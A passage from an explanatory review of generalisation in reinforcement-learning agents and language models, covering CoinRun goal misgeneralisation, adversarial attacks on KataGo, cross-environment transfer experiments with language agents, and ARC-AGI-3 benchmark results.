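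When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected it from the rest of the level in testing. *CoinRun* describes another remedy, in which the agent continued training in levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and learned to seek the coin.

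A little variety in training does not always prevent this failure. In a similar experiment, a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going there after the cheese moved. Langosco and colleagues then trained the mouse with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner. It continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

In another game, agents collected keys and earned rewards for opening chests with them. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so agents needed every key to get the most reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Some tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory at the top of the screen.

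A designer who knows which feature separates the intended goal from an easier substitute can fix the problem by adding a few training levels. But a complicated task may have many such features, and the designer may not know them all.

### What maze agents come to prefer

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Jason Brown and Edward Young tried to predict what agents will pursue in situations where their training doesn't determine the goal. They trained 108 agents in small mazes. Each maze contained a goal with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on a single goal. The other 96 were copies of these twelve that then trained on a second goal.

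In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and the agents had to choose between them, which they had never practised. One new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with every pair.

The agents might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as chess ratings do for players. If the scores of objects A and B are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the model's probability that the agent chooses A is

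$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

An agent should choose an object over one that scores 1 point lower 73% of the time. The researchers calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though nothing in their training had rewarded consistency between objects.

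Shape usually had more influence than colour. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, would tend to favour other crosses over other red objects. Crosses were the most influential feature and the colour black the least. Brown and Young link the influence of shape to the known tendency of image-processing networks to rely on it. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so it would be premature to conclude that shape generally matters more than colour.

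Agents also continued to value the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second, even if the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a model that gives each colour and shape a number, and adds them up to get an object's value. Training raises the numbers for the goal's features until the goal's value reaches a ceiling $c$. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

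$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{c - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here $w$ is the list of numbers, and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. Suppose the ceiling is 4 and all the numbers start at 0. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it already has a value of 2 because it is red. The remaining 2 points are split equally, so red rises to 3 and ring to 1. An agent trained only on the red ring would have 2 for both red and ring.

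In this simplified example, the agent values the red cross, its old goal, at 5 and the red ring, its most recent training goal, at 4. It would therefore prefer the cross.

In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 parameters shared across 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects in the maze, and it predicted preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. A version fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so order mattered less than some individual cases suggest.

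Each training sequence had only one run, and all the agents used the same type of network and the same learning algorithm. It is also debatable whether the agents' choices count as failures, since the designers never specified which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should prefer. The study mainly shows that narrow training did not determine which object an agent would choose, and that the agent's history determined this fairly predictably.

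### Strong Go programs and weak opponents

Narrow experience can leave an agent with weaknesses even after extensive practice. KataGo, a Go program, trained by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. An early version beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat a far stronger version of KataGo almost every time, although amateurs could beat that opponent.

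The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won every game when KataGo did not search ahead, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo explored 4,096 continuations per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million continuations, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

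People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the program the huge advantage of nine extra stones at the start.

Self-play makes such an error hard to correct. KataGo learns to evaluate positions from the outcomes of its own games. If it wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, its opponent, a copy of itself, makes the same mistake and does not attack the ring. It also rates the moves that prepare the attack as bad, which they are against a competent player. Neither copy plays them, so the mistake never leads to a loss. Although the simulator allows every legal Go position, the training distribution includes only those that two copies of the same player tend to reach.

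In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker eventually lost all 50 games against a version searching only 32 continuations per move, but the defence failed against attackers that continued to train. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two further defences. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives results for attacks on rings, each by an attacker trained or retrained for the purpose.

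| Defender | Continuations searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same with more training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with newer attacks added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

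The defences had some effect, but none removed the weakness. Another new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 continuations, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Since the transformer had the original weakness too, they rule out convolutional networks as its cause and consider self-play a likely remaining explanation. They did not train a comparable program without self-play, so this is an inference, and the cause could be deep learning more generally.

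Positions missing from training can't be the whole explanation, because the defender in the nine-round experiment played 18% of its practice games against an attacker and lost to rings many times. It learned to defend against each version it met, but the next attacker won again by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Human players find these differences trivial. The defender apparently never learned the general idea of a ring.

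These win rates also come from opponents that searched specifically for a weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited that weakness in about three years of public use. An agent can play very well against ordinary opponents and still have a serious flaw that only a determined attacker would find.

### Very large families of tasks

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead trained agents on a vast range of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates both the landscapes and the games, some for several players. The agents trained in generations, each of which began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. They had no human demonstrations to copy.

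The resulting agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, all of which were also impossible for humans. The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels, by comparison, failed a third of the new levels in a much simpler game. This difference is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce general skills if the training is broad enough.

A later DeepMind agent, AdA, had several attempts at each unfamiliar task, so researchers could measure how fast it improved. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-designed, held-out tasks. Both improved with practice on most tasks, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few attempts. On the rest, the agent, the humans or both failed to improve. One version of the comparison divides each side's scores by its own maximum,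 so it shows who learned faster but not who performed better in the end.

The test tasks were new, but they used the same kind of simulated world and the same physics as the training tasks. The theory of learning from one generator suggests that agents should succeed under these conditions, given enough variety. Neither result shows how the agents would do in a world that works differently.

### Starting from pretrained vision

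An agent can also get some of its breadth before reinforcement learning begins. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 networks to compress what a robot sees into a short list of numbers, then trained over 10,000 policies in simulation using these numbers as input. Many of the policies were surprisingly robust to realistic changes, including the move from simulation to a real robot. How well a network's numbers worked on a simple test task reliably predicted how well the policies using them would generalise.

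The game experiments provide limited evidence about large pretrained models because the CoinRun agents learned to see and act from their training levels alone. An agent trained on 100 levels had almost no other experience. A pretrained language model may need far fewer than 4,000 environments to learn a general skill, or may lose much less than 33 points when it has too few. Measuring that loss requires experiments on language models.

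## Experiments with language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most experiments on language-model agents use GRPO, which compares each attempt at a task with the average of its group. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage (adjusted score) of 1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. If only one of the eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, so rare successes are reinforced most strongly. But if all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

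GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. It usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which may help the model keep skills it isn't being trained on.

### One training environment, five tests

Xi and colleagues trained two versions of the Qwen2.5 language model in this way, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used ALFWorld, WebShop, SearchQA, BabyAI and TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items. Each model trained in one environment and then took tests in all five. These are the larger model's scores out of 100:

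| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training on ALFWorld improved performance by 65.4 points on ALFWorld and by an average of 3.1 points in other environments. Across all five training environments, the average gain was 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 points in the training environment and 3.3 points in the others.

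Scores outside the training environment rose in 15 of the 20 cases, so narrow training usually preserved or slightly improved other skills. The largest drop was on WebShop after training on BabyAI, which lists the available actions.

Shared skills plausibly explain some of the gains. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into WebShop's search box and then struggled to use the results. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked out the relevant information, and its WebShop score rose by 18.5 points. Training in other environments helped little on ALFWorld, which returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command and so gives an agent with the wrong habits no hint about how to correct them.

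The researchers also had another language model classify the failed attempts. On WebShop, agents trained there contradicted or forgot earlier steps in 4.3% of their failures, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. Overconfidence, where agents settled on an answer and stopped checking it, accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting, including familiar environments.

Transfer was much stronger between tasks in the same environment. Xi and colleagues labelled tasks easy or hard according to how well the 7-billion-parameter model did on them before training. On WebShop, training this model on only the easy tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 after training on the hard tasks themselves. The effect was smaller on SearchQA, where training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1 and training on hard tasks raised it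 to 27.0. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

### Adding more environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 possible sequences. In 17 of them, its score in the first environment changed by less than 5 points during the second stage. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, it scored 86.3 on WebShop, almost the same as before the second stage, and 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only on TextCraft.

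The model's performance was less stable on tasks it had not practised. Its BabyAI score rose from 67.0 before training to 72.9 after training on ALFWorld, but further training on WebShop reduced it to 49.7.

Training in a second environment improved generalisation only slightly. Averaged over the 20 sequences, the model scored 3.8 points higher than the original model in the three environments it had not trained on, compared with 3.4 points higher after training in one environment. Some combinations did much better. For example, training on ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, higher than training on either one alone did. But two environments are very few, given that agents in CoinRun needed thousands of levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

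A model trained on a random mixture of all five environments scored well in all of them. Training on the five in sequence worked nearly as well, although the model forgot more of what it had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA. One model can therefore learn all five sets of skills, but because all five environments were used for training, the experiment doesn't show how the model would do in a new one.

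### Losses in unfamiliar environments

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and found losses where Xi and colleagues had mostly found small gains. Their environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and SciWorld. Even extensive reinforcement learning did not lift the model's near-zero success rate in SciWorld, as the arithmetic of GRPO would predict. The researchers therefore prepared a starting model by supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, together with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of it in one environment each, with these success rates in per cent:

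| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All 12 scores outside the training environments fell. The average drop was 6.7 points after training on ALFWorld, 4.7 after WebShop, 3.7 after Sokoban and 2.2 after SciWorld.

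Realism does not explain this order, since training on ALFWorld's household chores did more harm than training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles. Liu and colleagues suggest that two properties matter: how much text the agent has to read at each step and how long a plan it needs. ALFWorld's descriptions averaged 1,572 characters, compared with about 3,000 in the other environments. WebShop's descriptions were long, but its tasks needed the shortest plans. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to rule out others.

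They also considered whether training on ALFWorld caused larger losses in other environments only because the model had learned more from it. Doubling the training on Sokoban raised the gain on Sokoban from 36 points to 68, more than the 61 points gained on ALFWorld. The average loss in other environments rose to 4.7 points, still less than the loss after training on ALFWorld.

Both studies used WebShop and ALFWorld, and their results partly disagree. Training on WebShop lowered the ALFWorld score in both. Training on ALFWorld raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3 in Xi and colleagues' study but lowered it from 38.3 to 30.5 in Liu and colleagues'. Neither study isolates the cause of this difference, but they used different base models and prepared them differently. Liu and colleagues' model had already trained on WebShop examples, so it may have had more WebShop skill to lose.

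### Reducing the losses without new environments

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions in half of the training attempts, without changing the tasks or rewards. In ALFWorld, for example, an added detail might be that a wall was blue or that a monitor was showing a shopping page.

They tried this with the starting model described above and with another that had no supervised fine-tuning, only a short period of reinforcement learning on WebShop. Of the 15 scores in unfamiliar environments, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed the same, and the average gain was 2.8 points. The largest gain was on WebShop, where the second model's success rate after training on Sokoban rose from 15.0% to 24.8%.

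Adding the extra details did not change the number of environments, so part of the loss came from how little the descriptions varied within each environment. Covering parts of the screen with coloured rectangles had a similar benefit in CoinRun.

The models normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues removed this step from both training and testing, the success rate of the model trained on Sokoban rose from 49.8% to 74.8% on Sokoban but fell from 20.0% to 9.2% on ALFWorld. The model trained on ALFWorld dropped from 30.5% to 1.0% on WebShop. The researchers think that models that act without reasoning learn shortcuts specific to the training environment. However, models trained on WebShop solved more Sokoban puzzles without the written reasoning.

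Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped the model retain its skill at WebShop, which the supervised examples included, but not at Sokoban, which they didn't. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the model without supervised fine-tuning lost 19.4 points on WebShop, while the fine-tuned model lost only 4.3. After reinforcement learning on WebShop, the model without supervised fine-tuning kept its Sokoban score, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. A developer who doesn't know where an agent will be used therefore has reason to include as wide a range of tasks as possible in supervised fine-tuning.

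These two studies cover seven text environments and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Xi and colleagues found almost the same average transfer with 3 billion parameters as with 7 billion, but this range is too narrow to predict the behaviour of much larger models. They also used standard training settings without much tuning, so better settings might change the results.

### Wider transfer from a single domain

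Learning to predict an environment may transfer better than learning to act in one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. Its reinforcement learning used only data from a command-line terminal, where its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in web search and from 53.5 to 58.5 in calling external tools.

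The researchers conclude that the model learned general facts about how environments respond and how errors spread. But the starting model had not been trained to make this kind of prediction, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what the task required. Better predictions also do not necessarily lead to better actions.

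There is some evidence of transfer in agents that do act. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports training a model on sequences of four tasks in a version of the puzzle game FrozenLake. The model improved on larger maps and longer sequences, and also in two environments it had not trained on, a simulated terminal and another game. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and claim only some transfer between domains.

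### The same narrow training with and without reinforcement learning

Comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same narrow tasks helps separate the effect of the tasks from that of the training method.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, made this comparison with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which can process images as well as text. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, it followed directions through city streets. It had to answer with compass directions in training and with "left" and "right" in the test.

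The researchers also changed what the model saw. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it on routes in New York and tested it in cities around the world. Both methods started from the same model and used equal amounts of computation. The figures are success rates in per cent, except that the two rows on changed directions give the share of correct steps:

| Change from training to test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
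|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, with images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions, text only | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them all. But the gains under the new card values were small and depended on letting the model revise its answers. With the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning added 6 points when the model could make up to ten checked attempts at a problem, but half a point when it could make only one.

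Reinforcement learning also needed a suitable starting point. Without any supervised fine-tuning, the model's answers to the card problems were so rambling that the training program could not extract a result to reward, and every run failed. When Chu and colleagues started from a model with too much supervised fine-tuning, it kept applying the old card rule, and reinforcement learning did not restore its performance under the new one.

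Training on mathematics produced a similar contrast. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 publicly available models. Those trained by reinforcement learning generally carried their gains in mathematics over to other subjects, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers then trained one 14-billion-parameter model by both methods on the same mathematics problems. Its average scores were:

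| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both copies of the model were trained only on mathematics. The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on the tasks in the last column, while the other lost more than half of its score on them. So narrow training does not by itself make a model forget.

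Huan and colleagues attributed the difference to how much each method changed the model. Supervised fine-tuning changed its internal activity and next-word probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did, including on subjects unrelated to mathematics. One likely reason is that the supervised copy imitated solutions written by a larger model, while the other copy learned from its own attempts, which were already fairly probable outputs for it.

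If so, better examples could make supervised fine-tuning less harmful. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the examples used to train models that process images and text, to narrow the gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' result also supports this idea. The ALFWorld and WebShop examples in their supervised stage came from the model itself and helped it retain those skills, even though they weren't selected for success.

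### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, an agent's performance in an unfamiliar environment depends mainly on what the model learned in pretraining.

The usual test gives a model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on any one attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ is

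$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an untrained model has a 1% chance of solving any problem in a set on each attempt, and so a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose also that a trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model does far better with one attempt per problem (80% against 1%) but worse with 256 (80% against 92%).

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested language models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the models they started from when given few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. In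 a separate training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the untrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this method can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more likely.

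A team at NVIDIA takes the opposite view in its work on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), arguing that much longer training expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The model trained on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Training included a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, and the researchers occasionally replaced that copy with a more recent version to keep the model improving.

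Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the requested format, and the model often made no meaningful progress on the harder types of puzzle. The scores are also averages over single attempts, and Yue and colleagues expect such averages to rise even if a model learns nothing new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a more recent reply on the same side, argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities.

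Two studies from autumn 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. The researchers attribute most of the benefit of short training to better formatting, but found that longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

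In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on single attempts from 10.3% to 19.8%. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 61.6% of the problems before training and 61.4% after.

The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice of word, or part of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain on single attempts. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, cut its success rate by more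 than half. Training had apparently taught the model when to write "Wait", which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

The combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone. The trained model's choices were therefore useful in ways that its own pass@k score did not reflect. But the combination's lead over the original model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created new lines of reasoning. They also note that a limited number of attempts cannot show everything a model can produce.

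Whether the ability is new matters less for an agent that gets only one chance, since doubling the success rate on first attempts is valuable either way. It matters more in environments where the original model never succeeds, because GRPO then has no success to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning can create skills in other settings. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to play from their training levels alone. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models may lack effective ways to explore, or may not interact with an environment over enough steps to gain new kinds of experience. Their tests used problems that a model answers in one go, so the tests do not show whether long practice in rich environments would add abilities that pretraining did not supply.

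## How the strongest models handle unfamiliar games and unsolved problems

The companies that build the strongest language models rarely disclose which environments they used for reinforcement learning, so outside researchers cannot vary the training and measure the effect the way the CoinRun team did. They can only test the finished models on tasks the models are unlikely to have practised. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, is a prominent test of this kind.

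### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the games in March 2026 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols, and has to discover this by experimenting. Each game has several levels. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

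The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable symbols, so a player needs little knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, shapes, movement and things that pursue goals. They published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so that a model tuned to the public set gains little. Official scores for the leading models come from 55 of the private games.

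When the foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The designers dropped any game that didn't meet this standard.

The score depends on how many moves the model needs. If the median person who finished a level took $h$ moves and the model took $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

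with a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes 20 moves where a person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that finishes the first level as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 1/15, or 6.7%. A model with a total below 1% has therefore achieved almost nothing.

A score of 100% is also higher than a typical person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

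### From under 1% to 100%

These are some of the official scores from 2026, in per cent:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.0 | 97.7 |

The November figures are from two newsletters by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

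In the spring, models often understood a single move without understanding the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that this was the most common failure in the two models' recorded reasoning. For instance, a model would notice that a key rotated an object but misunderstand what the rotation was for.

GPT-6 Astra did much better at this. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. On the adapted setup, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even once they could finish the games.

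Some of the early failures may have come from the visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. It could evidently discover hidden rules when the game was presented as text. But some of the original puzzles are spatial, so the text versions may also have been easier in other ways.

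### What the adapted setup changes

A model plays a game through software that shows it each new grid and carries out its chosen move. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the private reasoning behind the model's earlier moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI demonstrated the effect in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record got too long. The model could see what it had done recently but not why, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. For GPT-6 Astra, the best score on the private games rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

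These settings contain no information about the games, but people also write software with particular games in mind. Researchers at Duke University built such a program around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% in yet another.

OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so taking it away changes the interface, much like withholding measurements from an agent that manages crops. GPT-6 Astra's 37-point loss on the standard setup may come partly from this unfamiliar way of working, but part of it must come from having less information. Lack of information is also why the agents without memory in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game repeated wrong answers. Human testers could remember their thinking from a minute earlier, so the adapted setup is arguably the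 fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize maintains that a truly general AI should cope with the standard setup too, and now reports both scores.

In any case, the adapted setup cannot explain why the best score on the standard one rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months.

### Practice on similar games

Companies could have raised their scores by training models on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The foundation thinks something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the second, the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. Those are the correct codes in the test's data files, but nobody had given them to the model. A company can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check, which could produce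 millions of examples.

Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and has not explained the model's jump to 30.2% on that benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this jump with the model's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit a model trained on data from the same genre.

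Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on one unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower total score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by less than on ARC-AGI-3. Settling how broad the improvement was would require detailed results from many more unfamiliar games.

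If the companies did use lookalike games, the rise would resemble the result in CoinRun, where agents that practised on thousands of levels could handle new ones. It would show that broad practice works within a family of games, but it would be weak evidence about situations outside that family. Simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the private games were designed to differ from the published ones. All the games still share a format, though, and their rules and goals are fixed. ARC Prize cautions that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

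### Commercial games and long campaigns

Video games made for entertainment are longer and more varied. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that language models almost certainly fail at games they have not seen. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes their proposed test, in which a model would have to play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them, in about the time a person would need. They consider this far beyond current methods and think hardly anyone is seriously attempting it.

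Earlier results support the pessimism. *VideoGameBench* (May 2025) tested models on ten games from the 1990s, and the best models completed an average of 0.48% of each game. The models were told the basic controls and objectives, but they had to play in real time, so a model that took several seconds to consider a screen would fail even if it understood the game.

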